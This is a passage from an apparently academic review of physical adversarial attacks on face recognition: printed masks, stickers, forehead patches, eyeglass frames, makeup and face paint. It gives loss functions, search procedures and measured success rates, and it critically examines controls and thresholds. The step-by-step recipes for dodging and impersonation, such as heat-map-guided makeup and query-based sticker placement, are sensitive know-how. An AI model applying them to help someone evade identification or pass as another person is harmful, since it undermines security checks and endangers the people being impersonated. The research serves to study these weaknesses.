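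The program has to draw the same mask on many faces in many poses. To do this, the team used an existing neural network that estimates the 3D shape of a face from one photograph and stores it as a UV map. This is a flat chart that, like the Illinois team's mesh, matches the same points on different faces. The program transfers the face and the mask to this chart, shifts and rotates the mask slightly, varies its brightness and contrast, and converts the combination back to an ordinary picture.

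For a set of people $i$ with reference embeddings $e_i$, the mask $M$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,\theta}\left[\frac{\cos\big(f(R_\theta(M,x_i)),e_i\big)+1}{2}\right]+0.1\,\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

where $R_\theta$ draws the mask on photograph $x_i$ with random variations $\theta$. Because the average runs over people as well as viewing conditions, a detail that helps with only one face has little influence. The team used 500 photographs of 100 people. In image files of other people, the mask lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1, and masks computed for one person each did only about 0.1 better.

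The resulting pattern resembles the lower half of a man's face, even when the team computed it only from photographs of women. They suggest this may reveal a bias in the recognition models. The resemblance also raises the possibility that any printed face would work, so the team included masks showing an ordinary male face and an ordinary female face among the controls.

Thirty people, half of them women, each walked along a corridor towards a network camera seven times, once in each of six masks and once without a mask. MTCNN detected the faces. The ArcFace model used to compute the adversarial mask then compared them with references made from two photographs per person, with and without a standard mask drawn on. The drawn-on masks help the model recognise covered faces. The team set the match threshold at 0.38, at which 1% of comparisons between different people would have matched. The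 recognition rate is the share of frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the person.

| Worn in the corridor | Recognition rate |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% |
| Random coloured pixels | 54.76% |
| Standard blue mask | 53.04% |
| Printed male face | 30.85% |
| Printed female face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial pattern on paper | 4.61% |

In the controls, covering the mouth and nose lowers recognition by about 20 percentage points, and a printed face lowers it by roughly another 24. The computed pattern removes most of the rest. Fabric was slightly less effective than paper, which the study attributes to less accurate colours.

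The simulated surveillance system identified someone only after recognising them in seven of ten consecutive frames, so the recognition rate per frame doesn't show whether a person would avoid identification. The system identified at least 25 of the 30 people in every control mask, including the printed faces that had cut the recognition rate per frame to about 30%. It identified only one of the 30 in the adversarial fabric mask, though with so few people the 95% confidence interval for the share identified extends to about 17%.

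This is the most realistic test of worn patterns described so far, because the wearers moved and the system ran from detection to decision. But it was white-box and used one camera in one corridor. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared the Adversarial Mask method with a new one on a commercial camera whose software the researchers could not inspect. Five volunteers each held a phone near the mouth, displaying patches computed for that person. The Adversarial Mask method caused a wrong answer in 28% of trials, and the better of two variants of the new method did so in 56%. A phone covers less of the face than a mask does and doesn't follow the face's shape, so these results don't show how well the fabric mask would have worked.

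### Masks designed to look ordinary

Half a man's face is an odd thing to have printed on a mask. Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization*, tried to make the pattern look like a decorative mask and also set the harder goal of impersonation. Their SASMask method starts from style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one picture in the colours and textures of another. The network learns to minimise

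$$L_{\text{imp}}+\lambda_1\|M-M_0\|_1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M)+\lambda_3L_{\text{content}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{style}}$$

where $L_{\text{imp}}$ is the impersonation loss and $M_0$ is the mask that the same style would produce without an attack. The second term keeps the adversarial mask close to it. The content term preserves the shapes of the original design, and the style term compares how often pairs of visual features occur together anywhere in the picture, which captures texture but not layout.

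Some styles suit a given target better than others, so the program also learns a score $w_k$ for each available style. It blends the styles in the proportions

$$h_k=\frac{e^{w_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{w_j/\tau}}$$

and keeps only the highest-scoring one at the end. (In the paper's version, $\tau$ stands outside the exponent and cancels.) A small $\tau$ brings the blend close to a single choice. If two styles score 0.5 and 0.3, they get 55% and 45% of the weight when $\tau=1$, but 88% and 12% when $\tau=0.1$, the value Gong and colleagues used.

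The natural look lowered the success rate only slightly in image files. For one target, impersonation succeeded in 98.8% of attempts with all four extra terms and in 99.7% without them.

For the physical test, five women and five men wore paper masks in front of a camera. The team took ten video frames per person and mask, some from the front and some from either side. The recogniser was the ArcFace model they had attacked.

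| Worn | Frames | Accepted as the target |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100 | 1% |
| Surgical mask | 100 | 3% |
| Ordinary fashionable masks | 400 | 7.25% |
| Adversarial Mask method | 400 | 76.75% |
| SASMask | 400 | 85.25% |

Both adversarial masks clearly had a much larger effect than an ordinary print. The difference between the two is less certain, because each group of 400 frames comes from only 40 combinations of wearer and mask, and Zolfi and colleagues designed their method for dodging.

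The first three rows suggest that the threshold was lenient. Gong and colleagues set it by cross-validation and don't state its false match rate, but a system that accepts people in fashionable masks as somebody else in 7% of frames would be too permissive for access control. A stricter threshold would reduce the 85%, but the paper doesn't give the similarity scores needed to estimate by how much.

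The evidence that the mask looks natural is also indirect, because Gong and colleagues did not ask anyone whether it looked normal. They used structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. For one target, their mask scored 0.91 against the unattacked design, compared with 0.66 for the Adversarial Mask method. This score measures how little the attack changed the design, and their loss function directly rewards small changes.

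### Comparing the carriers

| Carrier | Area covered | Movement tested | What a bystander would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat sticker | Front of the hat, down to the eyes | Eight head positions, four people | A colourful rectangle on a low hat |
| Forehead patch (Pautov and colleagues) | 14 × 5 cm | Three photographs | A grey print stuck to the skin |
| Large glasses (Pautov and colleagues) | Frame and bridge, 16.5 cm wide | Five photographs | Oversized patterned frames |
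| Universal mask | Lower half of the face | 30 people walking | A mask with a printed face |
| Style-based mask | Lower half of the face | Front, left and right views, ten people | A decorative mask |

Masks offer the largest area for an adversarial pattern. Both mask studies used a pattern of 60 by 112 pixels on a face crop of 112 by 112, so it could cover as much as half of the recogniser's input, compared with about 6.5% for the first Carnegie Mellon frames. A mask also hides the nose and mouth, which may explain why it works so well below the eyes, where Pautov and colleagues had found a patch on the nose too weak.

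A mask also stays in view better than a hat sticker when the head moves. The sticker disappears as the head tips back, but a mask wraps around the face, so part of it is still visible from the side. Gong and colleagues photographed mask wearers from both sides but reported only one combined success rate, so the effect of turning the head remains unknown.

Researchers have measured the conspicuousness of these attacks less than their other properties. Wei and colleagues observe that even when attacks are designed to be inconspicuous, as with the universal mask and a later attack hidden in medical bandages, the evidence that they are is largely argument. Zolfi and colleagues reasoned that masks were everywhere during the pandemic. That was true of masks in general in 2021, but it is little evidence that people would overlook a mask with a printed face, or any mask on a street where few people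 still wear them.

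## Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect

Most of the groups that tested hats, forehead patches and masks had the weights of the recogniser they attacked. An attacker at an airport gate or in front of a shop's camera does not have the weights, but can attack without them in two ways.

An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can compute the pattern on a surrogate model and rely on transfer. This requires no contact with the target, but the attacker cannot check the pattern beforehand. The attacker can also search for a pattern by querying the target, as the Carnegie Mellon group did with Face++ in 2016. This fits the pattern to the real target, but it requires a system that accepts pictures from strangers and returns scores, which an online service may do but a street camera does not.

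### Why a patch fits its surrogate too closely

Two recognisers trained separately usually agree about ordinary faces because both were trained to get those right, but nothing in their training makes them agree about a block of bright speckle that neither has seen. A search that can set thousands of pixels freely uses whatever the surrogate reacts to, including quirks of its weights that the target doesn't share.

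Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, call this overfitting and report evidence of it. They used ArcFace to compute impersonation patches shaped like eyeglass frames, then tested them on CosFace, another embedding network. When the search started from the attacker's face, 37% of the patches also worked on CosFace, compared with 50% when it started from the target's face. Both versions fooled ArcFace every time, so success on the surrogate did not predict which would transfer better.

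The second sign was that raising the limit on how far the program could change each pixel improved transfer only up to about 40 brightness levels out of 255. Above that, transfer declined, and the extra freedom apparently helped only against the surrogate.

### Patches that a face generator can draw

Xiao and colleagues responded by restricting the search to patches that look like parts of a face. They used StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of numbers $s$ into a realistic portrait. The part of the portrait inside the eyeglass region becomes the patch.

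The program adjusts $s$ instead of the pixels, using gradients that pass through both the surrogate and the generator. It can change the thickness of an eyebrow or the colour of an eye, but it can't produce speckle. Recognisers have all learned to use facial features like these, so they should respond more similarly to changes in them than to speckle.

The group tested this explanation by replacing the generator's weights. The table shows how often impersonation succeeded in image files across 400 pairs of people from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality portraits. ArcFace was the surrogate model.

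| Content of the eyeglass region | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own features, pasted on | 47% | 37% | 30% |
| Free pixels, starting from the target's face | 100% | 50% | 34% |
| Generator with random weights | 26% | 1% | 1% |
| Generator trained on cars | 99% | 10% | 11% |
| Generator trained on faces | 100% | 58% | 46% |

The car generator also narrows the search, but its patches transferred much worse than patches with unconstrained pixels. A patch's resemblance to a face therefore matters, and a smaller search space does not help by itself.

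Pasting an image of the target's eye region onto the attacker's face takes no computation and achieved nearly two thirds of the best method's success rate on CosFace and FaceNet. With FaceNet as the surrogate, pasting did better than the generator, whose patches succeeded 28% of the time on ArcFace and 25% on CosFace. The paper's general claim that the method clearly outperforms pasting does not hold in that case.

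Dodging transferred more often than impersonation. Patches from the face generator, computed on ArcFace, succeeded in 61% of attempts against CosFace and 94% against FaceNet, compared with 30% and 71% for free-pixel patches. This comparison may overstate the generator's advantage, because the free-pixel patches for dodging had no limit on how far a pixel could change, and the lack of a limit had reduced transfer in impersonation. The experiment also had no control with ordinary frames.

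All these figures come from one-to-one comparisons. In a search of 400 people, where the target must rank above everyone else, including the attacker, the success rate of impersonation with the face generator fell to 34% on CosFace and 28% on FaceNet.

For the physical test, one volunteer wore printed eyeglass frames for three targets, and the group took 100 images from a frontal video for each. On CosFace, the generator's frames had average similarities to the targets of 0.27, 0.21 and 0.12, compared with 0.17, 0.18 and 0.04 for free pixels. On FaceNet, the generator's frames were clearly better for only one target. The group gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether the volunteer would have passed as any of the targets.

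*Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023) reports even better transfer, from ArcFace to CosFace, FaceNet and a compact network called MobileFace, in tests on image files.

### An ordinary sticker in a computed place

*Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) used real, ready-made stickers and searched only for where on the face to place them and at what angle. This reduced the search from thousands of pixel values to two quantities, few enough to find with queries. It also removed most of the problem of printing, since there was no computed colour to reproduce. The program kept the stickers off the eyes, mouth and other features to avoid disturbing liveness checks.

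The group first tried every permitted position on 1,000 photographs from each of two collections, with FaceNet as the target. The successful positions formed clusters on more than 96% of the faces that could be attacked, so a search can look for better positions near good ones.

The method is a form of differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates by combining them. It begins with 120 random placements, draws each on the photograph and queries the target. Some new candidates come from the formula

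$$c=b+0.5\,(u-v)$$

where $b$ is the best placement so far and $u$ and $v$ are two others. For instance, if the best angle is 40 degrees and the other two are 90 and 50, the new one is 60. The program finds further candidates by testing eight positions around each of the best placements. A new candidate replaces an old one only if it does better, and the search stops after 30 rounds at most. For dodging, the program first lowers the score of the right person. Once somebody else comes close, it concentrates on raising that person above the right one.

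The table gives the results for one sticker on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs. The targets were closed-set classifiers built on three embedding networks.

| Network | Dodging | Average queries | Dodging by exhaustive search | Impersonation | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 76% | 478 | 80% | 50% | 715 |
| SphereFace | 64% | 629 | 67% | 31% | 870 |
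| CosFace | 70% | 484 | 74% | 46% | 658 |

The search found nearly all the attacks available with this sticker and used fewer queries on average than the exhaustive version, which needed more than 11,000. But the averages include only successful attacks. A failed search runs all 30 rounds and uses at least 3,600 queries.

The impersonation rates are for an easy case, because the target was always the person the network already ranked second, whereas the Carnegie Mellon team had chosen its targets at random. The success rate for dodging with the same sticker fell from 76% to 44% when FaceNet compared embeddings directly instead of using a classifier.

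Wei and colleagues compare these rates with those of hat stickers and eyeglass frames computed on other models, which dodged the same networks in only 10 to 29% of attempts. These low rates confirm that those patterns transfer poorly, but the comparison is uneven because only the sticker search could query the target.

In the physical test, people wore the stickers and moved their heads in front of a camera. For the nine reported subjects, the networks gave a wrong name in 82 to 98% of video frames. When the search did not account for how a sticker bends on the cheek, the range was 33 to 60%. The higher rates exceed those in image files, which would be surprising unless the search had already succeeded for these subjects. The paper describes them only as "some subjects". It also does not test stickers in random places, so it does not measure the benefit of choosing the position.

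### Using a few queries to steer the surrogates

The two routes can also work together. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, computed the pattern with gradients from several surrogates and used queries to adjust the recipe. For surrogates $f_1,\dots,f_n$, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\ell_i$$

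where $\ell_i$ is the loss on surrogate $i$ and $\rho_i$ its weight. A learning program proposes the patch's position, the weights and the step size, and the target's scores tell it which proposals helped. With three surrogates, it has to choose six numbers, while a patch of 25 by 30 pixels has 2,250 colour values.

The 2022 study also ran the two earlier methods under the same conditions, on image files and a gallery of 5,752 people.

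| Method | Queries per successful dodging attack | Dodging: FaceNet | Dodging: ArcFace | Dodging: CosFace | Impersonation, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-restricted patch | None | 59% | 57% | 57% | 24–29% |
| Adversarial sticker | 408–514 | 49% | 35% | 43% | 29–42% |
| Surrogates and queries combined | 11–27 | 97% | 72% | 63% | 40–73% |

A few dozen queries were enough because the attack had already derived most of the pattern from the surrogates. When the target was an ArcFace model, the surrogate with the same architecture had the most influence, so guessing the target's architecture correctly helps an attacker. The test had no match threshold, and dodging counted as a success whenever the model ranked any other person first.

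### A forehead patch built from grey blobs

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, September 2025) describes a search that needs no gradients, even on the surrogate. It starts with a blank grey patch for the forehead. Each round generates random elliptical blobs with soft edges, adds each one separately to the current patch and keeps the version with the lowest score. The two halves of the patch mirror each other. At regular intervals, the search restarts from a blank patch but keeps a copy of the best one so far.

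The score uses two photographs, $A$ and $B$, of the same person:

$$L(P)=\sum_{x,y\in\{A,B\}}\cos\big(f(x\text{ with patch }P),\,f(y)\big)$$

Kaznacheev and colleagues give their query budget as about 10,000 in one place and about 20,000 in another, with 32 queries per round. They cite a commercial service that allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and, by default, 10 a second on its paid tier. 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours on the free tier or about 17 minutes on the paid one. But they sent all their queries to their own ArcFace model. They made the patch without querying FaceNet or SphereFace, so the results on these two networks test whether it transfers.

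The table shows how often the similarity between two LFW photographs of the same person fell below the match threshold when the patch was added digitally.

| Forehead | ArcFace (surrogate) | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned rectangle | 2% | 16% | 29% |
| Another person's forehead | 6% | 68% | 58% |
| Computed patch | 81% | 86% | 99% |

On ArcFace, almost all of the effect comes from computing the patch. On FaceNet, pasting on a stranger's forehead works in 68% of cases, and the computed patch adds only 18 percentage points. When either mirror symmetry or restarts were removed, the patch did no better against FaceNet than the pasted forehead. A colour version did worse, at 58%.

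The part just above the eyebrows was essential, but the group could trim the top with little loss. Komkov and Petiushko's hat stickers had also moved towards the eyebrows.

For the physical test, the group filmed each of ten people for 60 seconds indoors and 60 seconds outdoors as they walked towards the camera wearing the printed patch. They added reference photographs of the participants to two large galleries and counted the video frames in which the recogniser matched the wearer to someone else. This happened in 63 to 72% of frames with ArcFace and 92 to 99% with FaceNet.

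It is odd for a patch to work better on a network that wasn't used to design it. The most likely reason is that FaceNet performs poorly when the forehead is covered, as the digital controls suggest. The group didn't film anyone wearing a plain rectangle or a patch showing another person's forehead, and didn't report an error rate for the same people without a patch, so we can't tell from the 99% figure how much the computed pattern contributed.

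### Commercial systems in image files and in front of a camera

Xiao and colleagues tested their generator-restricted frames on Face++ and Aliyun, two Chinese recognition services, without querying either one first. The 2021 sticker search also targeted an unnamed commercial service. In both cases, the researchers uploaded image files.

| Attack | Service | Queries | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
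| Generator-restricted frames | Face++ | None | 57–80% | 13–35% |
| Generator-restricted frames | Aliyun | None | 99–100% | 6–20% |
| Adversarial sticker | Unnamed | 467–594 on average | 39–46% | 35–40% |

The ranges for the frames cover three surrogate models, and those for the sticker cover three designs and two sets of photographs. Aliyun's results are consistent with a strict threshold. Without a test of ordinary frames, the near-perfect dodging rate can't be attributed to the pattern. The control for impersonation, pasting on the target's eye region, succeeded 24% of the time on Face++ and 9% on Aliyun.

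Two of the studies put a physical pattern in front of a camera and tested a commercial system. In the 2022 study, Wei and colleagues printed their patches on photographic paper and filmed people making small movements while facing the camera. The attacks worked in 100% and 83% of frames against FaceNet, but in only 33% and 25% against Tencent's recognition service (the higher figure in each pair appears to be for dodging). They filmed only attacks that had already worked in image files, so these rates exclude everyone for whom the search had failed.

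The phone-screen attack of March 2026 made no queries at all. Leonenkova and colleagues computed each patch on ArcFace, CosFace and a third embedding network, MagFace, by minimising the sum

$$\min_p\ \sum_{i=1}^{3}\cos\big(f_i(x\text{ with patch }m(p)),\,f_i(x)\big)$$

Here $m$ is median pooling, which replaces each small block of pixels with its median. This lets the program design a detailed patch for the screen even though the surrogates accept only 112 by 112 pixels.

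The commercial camera gave a wrong identity in 56% of trials with the variant that used a smoothness penalty, 48% with the variant that did not, 28% with the Adversarial Mask method, and 24% with each of two older methods. Each method had 125 trials, but these came from only five volunteers, each with five patches tested five times. The group had expected that a screen would make the penalty unnecessary and that patches without it would transfer better. However, the variant with the penalty also lowered similarity further on both other systems tested.

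For Face++, one of those systems, similarity remained between 0.755 and 0.804 for all five methods. The paper gives no success rate for Face++ and does not make clear whether the system received photographs of the phone or digitally altered pictures. It notes, without giving figures, that the camera still recognised people holding a black, white or randomly patterned screen.

### What transfer offers an attacker with no access

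*Adversarial Camouflage* shows how much an attack's outcome depends on the recogniser it targets. The researchers painted coloured patterns on 20 volunteers and tested ten recognisers, with thresholds set on unpainted photographs from the same day. The strongest pattern came from a search on TransFace, which is a transformer, a newer type of network than the convolutional ones used in most of these attacks.

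| Recogniser | No paint | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, two versions | 99–100% | 90–91% | 49–55% |
| TransFace (surrogate) | 100% | 97% | 91% |
| IResNet100, a large convolutional network | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The figures are recognition accuracy, so lower values mean a more successful attack. As with the blob patch, the pattern worked far better against FaceNet than against the network used to design it. A high transfer rate can therefore reflect a weak target more than a good pattern. The group's simulations had also overstated the pattern's effect, giving an average accuracy of 26% on generated images of faces painted with it.

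An attacker who knows nothing about the target can't tell which kind of network it uses. If it resembles FaceNet, dodging is likely, but a picture of a stranger's forehead or a similarly crude covering may produce much of the same effect. Against a stronger network, a computed pattern has a clearer advantage over such controls, but its success is much less certain. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues still treats transfer to unknown commercial systems, without querying them, as a central challenge. Researchers have also pursued it with makeup and printed three-dimensional masks.

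The evidence for impersonation without queries is weaker. The frames that transferred to commercial services were tested in image files and succeeded in at most 35% of attempts. The only test of a worn version produced similarity scores for one volunteer. Even at a 35% success rate, an attacker at a passport gate would fail about two times in three, and a failed attempt may bring a guard.

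## Makeup

Makeup has an advantage over anything worn or stuck on, because a guard is less likely to ask a traveller to wash it off than to remove a hat, mask or glasses. But the adversarial pattern is harder to produce, because someone has to copy it by hand, in cosmetic colours, onto curved and moving skin.

### What makeup does without a computed pattern

Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues (2021), in *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited*, tested an ArcFace model and a commercial recogniser on pictures they collected from makeup videos and websites. At a false match rate of 0.1%, everyday makeup had little effect on recognition. The two systems failed to match only 0.5% and 1.1% of those pictures with the same person's bare face.

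The results were very different for makeup artists who had made themselves up to look like somebody else. ArcFace failed to recognise the artist in 67% of pictures and the commercial system in 77%. Only 54 pictures were used to test impersonation, and each system accepted about 69% of them as the person the artist was imitating. At a much stricter threshold (a false match rate of 0.001%), this fell to 10% for ArcFace and 20% for the commercial system. The artists had posted the pictures to show off their skill, so these rates reflect the best work of very good makeup artists.

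Heavy makeup can defeat a face recogniser even without an adversarial pattern, so a computed design is only useful if it achieves the same with less makeup or less skill. To show this, a study has to compare the design with ordinary makeup of similar strength.

### Designing for an unsteady hand

Nobody can place a single red pixel on a cheek, and a camera usually fails to capture sharp changes of colour, as An, Yao and colleagues, in *ImU*, pointed out in 2023. They searched for impersonation makeup with StyleGAN, a face generator like the one that Xiao and colleagues used to keep speckle out of their patches. Their program converts several photographs of the attacker, taken from different angles, into lists of numbers $w_i$, then looks for one change $d$ that works for all of them:

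$$\min_d\ \sum_i \ell\big(f(G(w_i+d)),\,t\big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $f$ is the recogniser and $t$ is the target person. The change can affect features such as the eyebrows, eyeliner and skin colour.

Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Adversarial Examples involving Makeup Application*, built hand errors into the computation. They trained one network to add full-face makeup to a photograph and another to remove it, so that the made-up face stays close to the original. Before the made-up picture reaches the recogniser, the program blurs it, because a person cannot reproduce its exact edges. With $x$ for the blurred picture and $Z_c(x)$ for the classifier's raw score for person $c$, the attack part of the loss is

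$$\max\Big(Z_{\text{own}}(x)-\max_{c\neq\text{own}}Z_c(x),\ -5\Big)$$

If the wearer scores 6 and the highest-scoring other person scores 9, the loss is −3, and training continues until the gap reaches 5. Makeup that works only because of a sharp line stops working when blurred, so training does not favor it.

There is little evidence that this method works physically. Lin et al. attacked a white-box classifier trained to recognise eight laboratory colleagues. In the dodging test, the classifier never correctly identified the attacker wearing the makeup, and in 34% of video frames it identified the attacker as one particular colleague. They describe a figure of 84% in one place as the attack's accuracy and in another as the share of frames in which the classifier recognised the attacker. They report that some impersonation attempts failed, and they did not test ordinary makeup for comparison.

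### A heat map and a makeup artist

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, let a person choose the makeup and used the gradient only to decide where it should go. The team worked at Ben-Gurion University and the Japanese company NEC. They adapted the triplet loss, which developers use to train recognisers such as FaceNet. It normally brings two photographs of one person together and pushes a stranger's away. The team swapped the two roles:

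$$L=\max\big(0,\ \|f(x)-f(n)\|^2-\|f(x)-f(p)\|^2+0.8\big)$$

where $x$ is the attacker's photograph, $p$ another photograph of the attacker and $n$ one of a randomly chosen stranger. If the squared distances are 1.5 to the stranger and 0.3 to the attacker's own photograph, the loss is 2.0. If they become 1.1 and 1.0, it falls to 0.9.

The size of the gradient at each pixel gives a heat map of the face, which is brightest where a change would affect identification most. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

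1. Compute the heat map on a surrogate model.
2. Add makeup to the most important region with YouCam Makeup, a program for trying on cosmetics.
3. Test the picture on the surrogate, and repeat both steps if the model still recognises the person.

Stopping as soon as the attack succeeds keeps the makeup light. The team allowed only eye shadow, lashes, blush, lipstick, contouring and reshaped eyebrows, all in everyday colours. They ruled out drawn shapes and the colours blue, green and white.

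The surrogate was FaceNet and the target was an ArcFace model, which the attacker never queried. (The paper once calls ArcFace the surrogate, apparently by mistake.) Ten women and ten men aged 20 to 28 took part, each enrolled on a watchlist with two photographs. When the makeup was added digitally to images, the computed design hid all 20 participants from both models, while all 20 remained recognisable in random makeup. A makeup artist then copied both designs onto the participants' faces. Each participant walked along a corridor past two cameras three times. The table shows how often the system recognised them, as a share of the frames in which a face was detected.

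| Participants | No makeup | Random makeup | Computed makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All 20 | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

Random makeup of similar or greater strength accounts for about 14 of the 46 percentage points in the drop. Without this control, the whole drop would look like an effect of the computation. The control matters even more for the final decision, because the system raised an alarm only after recognising someone in seven frames, and it did so for 19 of the 20 people in random makeup and for nobody in computed makeup.

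The walks were short and the rates were noisy. Recognition without makeup ranged from 21% to 74% between participants, and random makeup raised the rate for three of them. The computed makeup had a much more consistent effect. The system never recognised 12 of the 20 people wearing it, and the highest rate for anyone was 5.22%.

The team revised the computed makeup until the surrogate failed, but never tried the random makeup against the surrogate. The comparison therefore shows that choosing makeup with a model's feedback works, but not how much the heat map contributes. Trying one everyday look after another on FaceNet might work nearly as well.

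The threshold may also have helped the attack. Guetta and colleagues set it at a cosine distance of 0.42. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, so a match would need a similarity above 0.58. Zolfi and colleagues required a similarity of only 0.38 in their corridor test of the universal mask, where an ArcFace model recognised uncovered faces in 75% of frames. A stricter threshold would help to explain the low recognition rate without makeup in Guetta and colleagues' test.

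### Eye shadow from a generator

*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attempts impersonation using only eye shadow. Its generator adds makeup to an image of the area around the attacker's eyes, and a discriminator compares the result with photographs of real eye makeup.

Pasting the new eye area onto the face would leave a visible seam. To remove it, the program keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels, which carry the detail, while shifting the overall colour towards the surrounding skin. It also uses content and style terms, like those used for the later decorative masks, to match the eye shadow to the rest of the photograph.

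To make the makeup transfer, Yin and colleagues trained the generator to fool models it had not just adapted to. Each round uses three surrogates and sets one of them, $F_s$, aside. With $\theta$ for the generator's weights, the loss on surrogate $F_i$ is

$$T_i(\theta)=1-\cos\big(F_i(\text{target}),\,F_i(\text{attacker with makeup from }G_\theta)\big)$$

The program takes a trial step against each of the other two surrogates and measures the loss of the changed generator on the one set aside. It then updates the original generator using both results:

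$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla T_i(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta\big[T_i(\theta)+T_s(\theta_i')\big]$$

The full update also includes the terms for realism and blending. A change that exploits a quirk of $F_i$ lowers the first loss but not the second, so it influences the update less than one that lowers both. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a program by having it adapt to new cases.

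The table shows how often impersonation succeeded in image files against a fourth model that was not used in training. Each column covers 1,000 pairs of people, and the thresholds correspond to a 1% false match rate.

| Target model | LFW: eye shadow | LFW: hat sticker | Makeup photographs: eye shadow | Makeup photographs: hat sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 7.6% | 3.7% | 23.3% | 8.0% |
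| IRSE50 | 17.2% | 15.7% | 59.1% | 34.2% |
| FaceNet | 6.0% | 2.8% | 33.2% | 12.2% |
| MobileFace | 22.0% | 20.4% | 63.7% | 41.4% |

Meta-learning accounted for little of the method's advantage. Training on the same surrogate models without setting one aside lowered the success rate by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

The much higher rates on the makeup photographs are hard to interpret, because Yin and colleagues do not report how often the same pairs matched with no eye shadow or with ordinary eye shadow. The models may have matched some of the pairs without the adversarial eye shadow. The generator also learned from only 198 pictures of eye makeup. *Adv-TGD* (2026) criticises makeup attacks in general for depending on such collections, because this introduces demographic bias and makes the attacks work less well when the wearer differs from the people in the collection.

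The physical test used eye shadow printed on temporary-tattoo stickers, not makeup applied by hand. Twenty people, balanced by gender and age, wore the stickers around their eyes and tried to pass as 20 others on Face++ and Microsoft's recognition service. The stickers did better than patterned hats and glasses across a range of thresholds, but the success rates appear only in a chart. The test supports transfer to commercial systems but doesn't show whether the attack would work with makeup applied by brush.

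Many later makeup attacks only edit image files. *Flux-Guard* (2026) describes one that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove a face's existing makeup before adding adversarial makeup.

### Stripes that anyone can paint

*Adversarial Camouflage*, the University of Luxembourg study from March 2026, takes the opposite approach and gives up on looking natural. *Adversarial Camouflage* limits the search to stripes and chevrons, described by their width, angle and colours. Each stripe must be at least a sixteenth of the picture's width, because finer ones would be impractical to paint. The program lays a pattern $P$ over the skin at 40% opacity,

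$$x'=0.6\,x+0.4\,P$$

so a skin pixel of brightness 200 under a stripe of 50 becomes 140. It then changes the width, angle and colours to lower the similarity between the painted face and its reference, averaged over many people, which gives one pattern for everyone. In a restricted mode, it may use only colours from a fixed list, an option the researchers relate to military camouflage.

The patterns were computed on four models and tested on ten: five convolutional networks trained on real faces (three IResNets and two FaceNets), two trained on artificial faces, and three transformers. Small errors in colour, width and angle usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, but by about four points for IResNet100 and TransFace.

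Before painting anyone, the researchers had ChatGPT's image generator redraw 92 photographs of 32 people with the patterns on their faces. Three painters then painted the 20 volunteers with water-based paint and paint sticks, taking 5 to 10 minutes per pattern. The researchers took 1,120 photographs in five head positions and at two distances. The table gives the average recognition accuracy of the ten models, except for the 29%, which covers only the four models used to compute patterns.

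| Test | No pattern | Random pattern | Best computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat overlay on photographs | 99% | 95% | 29% |
| Faces redrawn by the image generator | 99% | 88% | 26% |
| Painted faces | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The computed pattern lowered accuracy by 73 percentage points in the redrawn pictures but by 19 on real skin. Limiting the colours weakened the attack only slightly on skin, where accuracy was 82.8% with the best restricted stripes.

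The researchers attribute the weaker effect partly to an easy recognition task, with good, even light and thresholds set on photographs from the same day. The paint moved similarity scores towards the thresholds but often not past them. The image generator may also have exaggerated the pattern's effect in its pictures by altering the faces as it drew the pattern. It preserved identity when it redrew a face without a pattern, but the random pattern also had a larger effect in the generated pictures than in paint.

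The control on real faces was a single random pattern. In an earlier test on image files, one FaceNet model's accuracy ranged from 27% to 95% across 100 random patterns, so a different pattern might have looked much stronger or weaker. Several volunteers (no count is given) reported that they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while painted. The researchers suggest this may reflect a stricter threshold.

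### Who would notice

| | Guetta and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | *Adversarial Camouflage* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Dodging | Impersonation | Dodging |
| Attacker's knowledge | Weights of one surrogate, none of the target | Weights of several surrogates, none of the target | Weights of TransFace for the best pattern, none of the other nine models |
| People in the physical test | 20 | 20 | 20 |
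| Material on the face | Cosmetics | Tattoo stickers | Face paint |
| Ordinary or random control on real faces | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evidence of conspicuousness | A colour score computed on image files | The researchers' own comparison of pictures | No test with observers |

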